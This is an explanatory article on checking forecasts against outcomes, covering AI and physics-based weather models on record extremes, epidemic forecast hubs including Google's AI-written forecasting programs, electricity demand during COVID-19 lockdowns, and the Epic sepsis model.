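Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller after day five. The results for 2018 were similar.

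The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. The further a value went beyond the old record, the further the AI forecasts fell short of it, and the relationship was almost linear. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI forecasts have "an implicit cap" near the most extreme value in the training data, and that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Physical laws have no such cap, and Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, told Tandon that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

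ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours after the nominal start of a forecast, while HRES uses only three hours' worth. The AI forecasts that started from ERA5 therefore had a little more information from after the start time, but still did worse than HRES. However, GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, so some of the events counted as records may have been within the range of its training data.

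### Why a perfect forecast falls short on selected days

Part of the evidence for a cap would appear even if the forecaster were perfect. Suppose tomorrow's departure from the normal temperature is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The forecaster knows the predictable part exactly and gives it as her forecast. No other single-valued forecast has a lower expected squared error.

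On days that turned out 4 degrees above normal, each part contributed half on average, because neither varies more than the other, so her forecasts for those days average 2. On days that turned out 6 degrees above normal, her forecasts average 3. Her shortfall is 2 degrees in the first group and 3 in the second, and it grows in a straight line, much as the AI models' did. Yet her forecasts have no cap, and if we group the days by forecast instead, the days for which she forecast 3 turn out 3 degrees above normal on average.

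Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a general result in *Beyond the record* about checking forecasts only against outcomes above some threshold. If what the forecaster knows is held fixed, even a perfect forecast of the mean is too low on average for those outcomes, and raising the threshold can't make the shortfall smaller. Underprediction that grows with the size of the record is therefore no evidence either way about whether a model can extrapolate.

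Scoring forecasts only on extreme days rewards anyone who always forecasts extremes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues added checks for this. In one, they kept only the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors.

The example also doesn't explain HRES's success. A single run of a physical model is closer to one possible future than to an average. In the example, that means the predictable part plus a random part unrelated to the one in the actual weather. On days that turn out 4 degrees above normal, such runs also average 2 degrees above normal, but with more scatter, so they should have larger errors than the mean forecast. HRES had smaller errors. It may have contained more information about the next few days, forecast extremes too often, or shared local errors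 with the data used as the truth.

### Two versions of the truth

Measurements don't cover every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate of the weather. Two such estimates are ERA5 and the HRES analysis, which is the starting state of each new HRES forecast. ECMWF produces the HRES analysis with a newer version of its model and at finer resolution than ERA5. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring the AI models against ERA5 and scoring HRES against its own analysis.

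The two estimates disagree a lot about records. When Zhang and colleagues identified the 2020 records from the HRES analysis, still comparing against the old ERA5 maximum, the number of wind records rose from 53,345 to 338,235.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records defined by the years 1979 to 2019. They kept the forecasts and the selected events fixed and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The table shows the typical (root mean square) errors of forecasts made two days ahead, for the records that appear in ERA5.

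| Model | Heat, scored on ERA5 | Heat, scored on HRES analysis | Cold, scored on ERA5 | Cold, scored on HRES analysis | Wind, scored on ERA5 | Wind, scored on HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 2.51 °C | 1.25 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 2.00 °C | 1.69 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 2.26 °C | 1.70 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
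| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.91 °C | 1.69 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat and cold, HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against its own analysis. When each model is scored against its own data, HRES leads GraphCast on heat by 0.87 to 1.42. The ranking also reverses when all the weather of 2020 is included, so much of the reversal comes from differences between the two datasets that are unrelated to extremes.

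The choice of data can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted to the HRES analysis. They scored it on that analysis, and HRES again did better on records. HRES also had the smallest errors on observed wind records, whichever dataset was used to select the events or measure the errors. The evidence against the deterministic models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

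### Ensembles against ensembles

Wessel and colleagues argue that a forecast of the average and a single run of a physics-based model are different kinds of forecast, and that the fair test is to compare probabilistic forecasts with each other. In October 2026 they published such a test for heat over land in 2022, comparing GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. They treated the HRES analysis as the truth and again defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017.

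Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physical ensemble. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. Even a good ensemble normally misses some records this way, because records are selected for being extreme. But the selection was the same for all the ensembles, and the difference between them is large.

A count of misses leaves out false alarms, so Wessel and colleagues also used proper scores, which give forecasters the best average result when they state the true probabilities. One of these, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if a record was set and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a record a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average Brier score for heat records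 was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the physical ensemble.

For example, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts for London on 19 July 2022 when they were run four and a half days ahead. The physical ensemble then settled on temperatures that were too low, and every member's forecast was below the actual temperature both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

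Weather services usually correct the physical ensemble statistically before they use it, so the raw ensemble is a weak baseline. Wessel and colleagues fitted a standard correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2022. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of the records entirely, about the same as WeatherNext 2, and its Brier score was 14% better than the raw ensemble's. This implies that WeatherNext 2 scored about 12% better than the corrected ensemble (1 − 0.76/0.86), which is a fairer measure of its advantage than the 24% over the raw ensemble.

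The results also depend on which dataset is used as the truth. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records on the fine grid and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Both AI ensembles had been adjusted to the HRES analysis. When Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5 instead, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead over the physical ensemble, and they predicted records worse than it did at midnight Greenwich time. In 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against the HRES analysis.

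To settle this, the team used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which support the AI models' lead. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the raw physical ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. About half of the station records still lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a grid cell is an average over many kilometres, while a thermometer measures one spot.

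Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's good results on records to its being a single physical run, which doesn't shrink towards the average. The selection example suggests that this doesn't fully explain them. They found that HRES was above the physical ensemble's mean on more than 80% of heat records, whereas a run with an unrelated random part would be above it about half the time. HRES therefore seems to have shared something with its own analysis that the ensemble lacked, either real information or the same local bias.

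### How far beyond the record

A value 0.1 degrees above the old record hardly tests extrapolation, so Van Velthoven and colleagues sorted the records of 2022 by depth, which is how far each one exceeded the old record relative to how much the yearly maximum usually varies. If the highest July temperature at some place typically varies by 2 degrees and the record is 38, a depth of two starts at 42.

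Their historical period ran to 2021, so no model was trained on data from after it. They compared four AI ensembles with IFS-ENS at lead times of 2 to 10 days. The AI ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The main score adds up the Brier score over every threshold beyond the record, so it measures how well a forecast predicts both whether a record is broken and by how much. They treated ERA5 as the truth except where they say otherwise.

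In two-day forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physical ensemble for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. In ten-day forecasts, the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The advantage for heat records grew with depth, reaching 55–62% at a depth of two in two-day forecasts.

The models did less well on wind. At two days, three of the four scored 16–19% better than the physical ensemble, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. At ten days and a depth of two, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell about 5% behind the ensemble. ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every depth and lead time up to that point.

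These scores improve when a model predicts records better or gives fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2's heat forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of the gain at the record boundary came from cases where no record was broken. On the heat records that occurred, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physical ensemble's, and at a depth of two they were 18% worse. But on the cold records that occurred, all four AI ensembles did better than the physical ensemble at a depth of two, and WeatherNext 2 had about half its error beyond the threshold.

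Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast unprecedented heat. The deepest heat category also has only 28 cases, some probably from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave. The physical ensemble predicted these records more than eight times as often as they appeared in ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect a mismatch between ECMWF's current model and ERA5, which supplied the record thresholds. When they checked the forecasts against the HRES analysis, three of the four AI ensembles generally did worse than the physical one at the boundary for heat, but mostly did better at greater depths.

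### Misses and false alarms

A third reply, which Zhang himself co-wrote, came the same month. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three deterministic AI models on records in 2022, using the HRES analysis as the truth for all four. The AI models were versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather made for operational use, and Aurora, a model from 2025.

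When they scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally did best, as it had in April. On a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did much worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. The table shows why, with their counts converted to numbers per 100 heat records that occurred, pooled over lead times of 1 to 10 days.

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
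|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES correctly forecast about 26 more records than Aurora but also gave about 88 more false alarms. For a city that would use either forecast without adjusting it, HRES is the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below that ratio, Aurora is better. The score that favoured the AI models also doesn't reflect every user's priorities, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far on opposite sides of the threshold.

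A city could also adjust the forecasts, for instance by issuing a heat warning whenever Aurora predicts a temperature within a degree of the record. To measure how much such adjustments could help, Biegert and colleagues worked out the best correction for each model after the fact. With these corrections, the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather the weakest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper from some of the same statisticians, found that AI models mostly had more potential than physical ones after such a correction. Both results overstate what a forecaster could achieve, because the corrections were tested on the same outcomes used to work them out.

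The AI models were again weakest on wind, missing 90–96% of the wind records, while HRES missed 62%. HRES forecast about the right number of wind and cold records overall, so forecasting too many extremes can explain its success only for heat.

### How much the replies settle

All three replies are preprints, and their main tests cover a single year, 2022. A few large heatwaves can dominate one year's results. Wessel and colleagues looked only at temperature, which varies smoothly and gives large samples. None of the three tested rainfall, and their grids were too coarse to test the strongest local gusts.

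The training periods also differ. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a version trained on data through 2021. Wessel and colleagues probably used the same version. If so, its training data could already have included values as extreme as those counted as records, since a record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 maximum. But GenCast-mini's training data ended in 2018 and it still led on heat and cold records when scored on ERA5, so recent training data can't explain all of the AI advantage.

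Weather that sets a local record may still resemble many examples in a global model's training data. A record temperature for March in Madrid may be ordinary there in May, and in March somewhere further south. This limits what any of these studies, including the one from April, can show about extrapolation.

Wessel and colleagues conclude that any trouble AI models may have extrapolating doesn't currently make AI ensembles worse than the physical ensemble at forecasting record heat. The evidence supports this fairly well for the raw physical ensemble in 2022, but it doesn't yet support the same claim for wind.

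### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Removing extreme events from the training data is a more direct test of extrapolation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in 2025 with tropical cyclones and the model FourCastNet, in a study of "gray swans", events that are physically plausible but absent from the record. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), the model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class, when it was trained without the strongest cyclones. Zhang and colleagues report that its cyclone forecasts improved substantially when the training data included such storms.

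This is better evidence of a limit than the shortfall on records, because the selection effect applies to both versions of the model and so can't easily explain why one did so much better. But the result comes from one early deterministic model, and a probabilistic model might do better.

GraphCast predicted the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024 well, although nothing like it had happened there before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may cope with an event that is new to one region if it resembles past extremes elsewhere. The model has no similar example to draw on when a cyclone is stronger than any in its training data, from any ocean.

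Other work shows that some learned models can produce events beyond their training range. The paper on rainfall records describes StormGen, a program that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers withheld the longest and most intense storms from training, and it still generated many storms in that range. Generating such storms is useful for estimating flood risk, but it is easier than forecasting because a generated storm only has to be realistic, while a forecast has to match the storm that follows from today's weather.

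In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that let them trace how each small change in the starting state affects the outcome, and searched for changes that would turn Fiona into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. Small changes gave the storm a track like Sandy's and lowered its central pressure by more than 20 hectopascals, making it more intense. They found similar results for four other hurricanes. The altered storms never happened, so nobody can check them against observations.

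For cyclones that did happen, AI ensembles now predict the track, but not the strength, better than the physical ensemble, IFS-ENS. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of 178 storms of at least hurricane strength. For 2025, they could compare track forecasts for 41 storms. WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than IFS-ENS did for about 90% of these storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI models also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately than IFS-ENS.

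Their peak winds were too weak, however, while the physical ensemble's average peak wind stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis. ERA5 may be part of the cause, because it underestimates cyclones' maximum winds and both models learned mainly from it. Further training on the HRES analysis didn't remove the bias. If ERA5 is part of the cause, training data that included the storms' strongest winds could help without any change to the model. Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong storms from training, so their results don't contradict the gray-swan study.

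### A warmer climate

The tests on record-breaking weather already include some warming. Zhang and colleagues' data for 2020 had almost five times as many heat records as cold records, but in a stable climate the two numbers should be much closer. GenCast-mini's results for 2022, four years after its training data ended, suggest that a few years of warming don't ruin a model's forecasts.

These studies can't show how such a model would do in a climate several degrees warmer, because no archive contains weather from such a climate. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing AI models on weather from large sets of climate simulations, which contain events that have never been observed. The AI models would then be judged against the simulations, so any error the simulations make about a warmer world would carry over into the test. Zhang and colleagues propose also training on simulations of other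 climates, or combining learned components with physical equations.

Yearly retraining should be enough for daily forecasts to keep up with gradual warming, but it can't supply examples of an unprecedented heatwave. The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest broke local temperature records by up to 5 °C. In a conference talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues listed it among the events that AI models had forecast less well than HRES.

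## Epidemic and electricity-demand forecasts checked against what happened

Unlike the weather, epidemics and electricity demand depend on what people do, which can change within days, sometimes because of the forecasts themselves. Both fields have years of past forecasts that can be checked against what happened. For epidemics, the best record comes from the United States, where dozens of teams submit weekly forecasts to public archives.

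### Why four weeks is a long time in an epidemic

A person with flu or COVID-19 infects others within days. Those infections add up to a wave that rises and falls over weeks. Over months and years, immunity wears off and new variants of the virus appear. These time scales affect each other. For example, a large wave leaves many people immune, which makes the next one smaller.

While a wave is growing, infections multiply by roughly the same factor every day, so a small error in the growth rate compounds. If a forecaster's daily rate is wrong by r, her forecast for d days ahead is wrong by a factor of e^(rd). If infections grow by 4% a day and she estimates 3%, her forecast is 7% too low after one week and 24% too low after four. Missing a turn causes a much larger error. If she expects 4% daily growth and infections instead start falling by 2% a day, her four-week forecast is more than five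 times the actual number.

Late reports cause the same kind of error. Suppose hospital admissions are growing by 30% a week, but a tenth of last week's reports haven't arrived. The forecaster then starts from a count that is 10% too low and sees growth of only 17% (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). If she extends that growth for four weeks, her forecast is 41% too low (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor's visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive one to two weeks late. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends to fill this gap by estimating current flu activity from people's searches. These estimates were not strictly forecasts, since they described the present.

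*Social media*, a review of new methods for tracking outbreaks, explains how Google Flu Trends worked. Google counted how often people in each state made each of 50 million common searches, and tested how closely each search had followed the CDC's past flu figures. It combined the 45 best matches in a linear model that used the odds that a search was about flu to estimate the odds that a doctor's visit was. Early reports put the model's accuracy at 97%.

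*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google Flu Trends went wrong at two critical times. In 2009 it missed the first American wave of the H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google built a new model that September with data from the start of the pandemic, which produced better estimates of the second wave. In the winter of 2012–13, the system substantially overestimated flu activity and put the peak three weeks late. Google recalibrated it again, but stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

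*Social media* reports two explanations for the overestimates: prominent news coverage of flu prompted more people to search for it, and the system couldn't distinguish searches about flu from searches about illnesses with similar symptoms. In both cases, the model stayed the same while the link between searches and actual flu changed.

How Google chose the queries may also have contributed. Among 50 million candidates, some will match a few years of flu data by chance, and others will match because they also peak in winter. Neither kind helps track a pandemic that arrives in spring.

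Google could not have known in advance how much the news would increase searches in 2012–13. But CDC's figures kept arriving within two weeks, so a model that compared its recent estimates with them could have corrected much of the error during the season. The long overestimate was therefore a failure to use a predictable pattern in the data. Newer systems usually combine search data with surveillance data. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a system that uses Google search trends alongside traditional surveillance data.

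### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths before the outcomes were known. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models and more than 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Every week the Hub combined the latest forecasts into an ensemble, which CDC used in its public statements.

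Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, checked 28 of these models' forecasts of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The teams had given ranges as well as single values, so the main measure was the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalizes ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome. Lower scores are better. Relative WIS compares a model's score with that of a baseline that predicts next week's deaths will equal last week's.

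The ensemble had a relative weighted interval score (WIS) of 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline. The best two individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64, while nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble was the best forecast for a particular state and week less often than any other model, but it was the only model that ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

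Machine learning had no clear advantage or disadvantage. The deep-learning model GT-DeepCOVID scored 0.75, placing it in the leading group with models that simulate disease spread and models that extrapolate recent trends. Extra data, such as records of how much people moved around, didn't guarantee good forecasts.

Across the teams that forecast all 50 states, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead, with 2.9 to 4 times as much error as at one week. Over the first month, the best models' advantage over the baseline increased, because the baseline repeats last week's number and its error grew faster. The lowest average WIS at one week was 24.9, against 35.8 for the baseline (a skill of 0.30). At four weeks it was 39.9, against 70.1 (a skill of 0.43).

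Cramer and colleagues also examined four waves in which deaths changed fast. The models' forecasts were generally too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell. In North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% ranges. Deaths are probably easier to forecast than cases or hospital admissions, because they lag behind both.

As with record temperatures, some of this pattern would appear even in perfect forecasts, because the researchers picked these waves afterwards for their rapid changes. Cramer and colleagues point out that the forecaster's dilemma applies here.

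The overconfidence also appears when every week is included, so selection doesn't explain it. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained 90% of all outcomes, but most models did worse, and three captured only 31–34%. At long lead times, the models also gave too little probability to a rise in deaths. Forecasters can't know when the next variant will arrive, but they know one might and can extend their ranges upwards to allow for it. The models could therefore have estimated the risk of a new wave better, even if its date was unpredictable.

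### Flu forecasts up to 2026

The CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge called FluSight for more than ten years. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning models in the earlier seasons, when teams forecast doctor's visits, but did not consistently do better in the later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions. The CDC ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year.

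Flu returns every winter, but the size of the epidemic varies widely. According to *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), weekly flu hospital admissions in Pennsylvania peaked at 200 in the winter of 2021–22, then at 1,299, 933 and 4,318 in the next three. Shemetov and Weber (2025) point out in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* that the national data on hospital admissions start in 2020 and that the pandemic distorted the first two seasons. A model for 2024–25 therefore had, in effect, only two seasons from which to learn the yearly cycle.

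People have other information to draw on. In the Pennsylvania study, experts gave a 25% probability to the actual share of infections caused by the H3 flu subtype, while a statistical model gave it 6%. The experts' reasons for their flu forecasts that season included how well the vaccine matched the virus and how many people were getting vaccinated.

The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the best flu model in 2024–25 had an average weighted interval score (WIS, a measure of forecast error) of 128.6, compared with 140.8 for the ensemble. The best model's error was about 9% lower, but CDC could not have known beforehand which model that would be. Most models' widest prediction intervals were still too narrow, four years after the same problem appeared in COVID-19 forecasts.

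Influpaint, one of the models that did well that season, is a generative AI system that fills in the rest of a flu season much as image software fills in the missing part of a picture. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that it ranked 24th out of 27 on WIS in 2023–24. Its developers then improved the training data and the algorithm. This fits another finding from the ten-year review, that teams tend to forecast better the longer they take part.

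CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups into an ensemble and reported that accuracy in the 2025–26 season had again declined when flu changed quickly. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared the CDC ensemble with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, using 16 weekly markets for flu admissions from that season. The ensemble did better on every score, and the best mixture of the two gave the markets no weight, though the sample was small and covered only one season.

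### Forecasting programs written by AI

In September 2025, Google reported that AI-written models had beaten the Hub's ensemble. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in which a language model writes a forecasting program. ERA runs the program on past data and scores it. A search procedure then chooses which program the language model should rewrite next, balancing programs with high scores against those it has explored little. For COVID-19, each search produced about 2,000 programs. The finished program, which is often a fairly ordinary statistical model, produces the forecasts.

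The 2025 result came from a backtest on the 2024–25 season. For each period, ERA chose a program by its scores over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories. Its average weighted interval score (lower is better) was 26, against 29 for the ensemble. In a separate test, 14 strategies beat the ensemble, but that test covered only three weekly forecast dates in April 2025.

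The researchers used the admission figures as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, and acknowledged in their methods that they had ignored how these differed from the data available at the time. The human teams had worked with each week's incomplete figures. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much hospitals later revised the newest admission figure.

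| Later revision of the newest figure | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's forecasts and those they were compared with were equally good where revisions were minimal. Of the 1,430 forecasts, the nine with the largest revisions accounted for a fifth of Google's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that virtually all of the 11% gain came from the later data.

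Google's model was also 8% better where revisions were only 1–5%, but even revisions that small could explain the gap, because errors in the newest figure compound. By the method of the earlier example, a 3% shortfall grows to 14% four weeks later. The backtest therefore suggests that ERA was about as good as the ensemble, which is still impressive for programs that nobody wrote by hand.

Google tested the AI-written models live in the 2025–26 season. It submitted weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for flu from November 2025, and soon afterwards for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of these models "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC ensembles for all three diseases. *Empirical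 Research Assistance (ERA)*, a Google post by Dorfman and Brenner (2026), ranks Google first for each disease on accuracy averaged over the season.

These forecasts are much stronger evidence, because Google had to submit them before the outcomes occurred and with the same incomplete data as everyone else. Bracher and Funk find this evidence convincing but note that it doesn't contradict their criticism, since Google had switched from choosing one program to combining several, and a model's relative performance can vary a lot over time.

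The result warrants some caution because it covers one season, and a season's average doesn't show how the models did in the few weeks around the peak, when hospitals most need a forecast. Google Research (2026) also reports that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, consulted on the project, and that RSV had no public leaderboard as of April.

The AI-written programs made their forecasts without a new theory of learning. In the 2025 backtest, the most successful hybrids usually included one of two simple models. One uses historical averages for the time of year, and the other extrapolates from recent weeks. The first draws on the date and the second on recent history, which are the two kinds of information that the learner in the two-scale example needed.

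### Electricity demand during the lockdowns

Electricity demand is more regular than an epidemic, and forecasters can learn from thousands of daily cycles and hundreds of weekly ones. One common method, the generalized additive model, adds up separate curves for influences such as the hour, the time of year and the temperature. It works well as long as people keep responding to the clock and the weather as they did before.

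*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that standard models performed poorly from the start of the lockdown in March 2020. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates that lockdowns reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. French demand averages roughly 50 gigawatts, so forecasts from a model that ignored the lockdown would have been about a tenth too high. Demand recovered quickly when the restrictions ended, and in France it returned almost to its earlier level.

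Obst and colleagues tried two ways of adapting a model. A Kalman filter adjusts the model's coefficients after every new reading, by an amount that depends on how uncertain those coefficients are. Fine-tuning trains the old model a little further on recent data. Both methods had significantly smaller errors than the traditional models.

*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) tested similar remedies on New York City data from 21 March 2020, two weeks after the state declared an emergency, to the middle of the year. It combined fine-tuning on new readings with data on people's mobility, which directly reflect changes in behaviour. The mobility data reduced a neural network's average percentage error by 3.38%, and very little lockdown data was enough to calibrate the correction.

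How much a model should adapt depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Suppose a lockdown cuts electricity demand by 10% for eight weeks, and each week a model closes 30% of the remaining gap between its forecast and actual demand. Its forecasts for the coming week are 11% too high at first, then 7.8%, 5.4% and 3.8%, and the error is almost gone by the eighth week. But if the operator then uses that model to forecast the following winter, when demand is back to normal, the forecast is more than 9% too low, while a model that had never adapted would have been right.

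This happened to the 2024 study's forecasts, which had long lead times. In the spring of 2020, demand stayed low for only part of the period they covered. The researchers then gave the model the dates of the lockdowns, which no forecaster had in advance. The model could then separate the lockdown from normal demand, but the researchers found it hard to represent such sudden breaks with exponential smoothing, a standard method that updates a level a little at a time. The test shows how much of the error came from not knowing the dates, but not what anyone could have forecast without them.

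The slow growth of rooftop solar makes fast changes in electricity demand harder to predict. Forecasters commonly estimate solar output from the installed capacity and the expected sunshine, then subtract it from demand. If a city has panels that can produce 2 gigawatts, and unexpected cloud cuts their output by 30% of that capacity, midday demand will be 0.6 gigawatts higher than forecast. With twice as many panels, the same cloud causes an error of 1.2 gigawatts. Even forecasters who only predict the next day's demand therefore need to keep their figure for installed capacity up to date.

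Data centres make electricity demand harder to forecast, mainly at long lead times. One site can use as much power as a town, and its opening date depends on a company's plans, which planners can't infer from past demand. They work instead from requests for grid connections and usually prepare several scenarios, because developers abandon some projects and may request power for the same project in several places.

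### Which errors forecasters could have avoided

The drop in French electricity demand could be predicted a few days ahead, though not months ahead. French data contained no precedent for it, but Italy had locked down eight days before France, and Obst and colleagues used the change in Italian demand to anticipate the change in France. Their paper came out that September, so it shows more about what the data allowed than about what control rooms managed at the time.

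The evidence tends to suggest that turning points in an epidemic are unpredictable. In early December 2020, the ensemble's worst week for four-week forecasts, 15 of 26 other models did better. But the leading models changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, which suggests that none had captured a pattern the others missed. Apart from the ensemble, only one model was in the top three in three of the four phases. Nobody appears to have had a dependable method for predicting the turns, although one may still exist.

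Bracher and Funk's comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much late data added to forecast error. Google's backtested model and the CDC ensemble were equally good when the newest figures were nearly complete. If they were equally good in general, complete data would have removed about 11% of the ensemble's error in 2024–25.

Forecasters can recover some of the lost accuracy even without faster reporting. Revisions are especially large around the holidays, and the forecasts dated 28 December 2024 alone account for 28% of the difference between the two models. Because the holidays fall at the same time each year, a forecaster who keeps both the original and corrected figures can learn how far late-December counts usually fall short and adjust for it.

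## Clinical prediction models followed after deployment

Many hospitals use clinical prediction models to estimate how likely a patient is to develop a certain condition, need intensive care or return within a month. Staff then treat the patients at highest risk, which can prevent the predicted event.

Hospitals change on at least four time scales. A patient's blood pressure can collapse within hours. Staffing varies over the week, so on a Sunday there may be fewer people to take measurements and order tests. Respiratory infections fill beds in winter. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, points out that models can get worse over years as coding (how staff record diagnoses), laboratory equipment, treatment and the mix of patients change. The slow changes also affect the fast ones. For example, if a new laboratory machine returns results an hour sooner, a model gets fresher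 information about each patient than it had in training.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

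*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the AUROC, which scores how well a model ranks patients by risk (guessing gets 0.5). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

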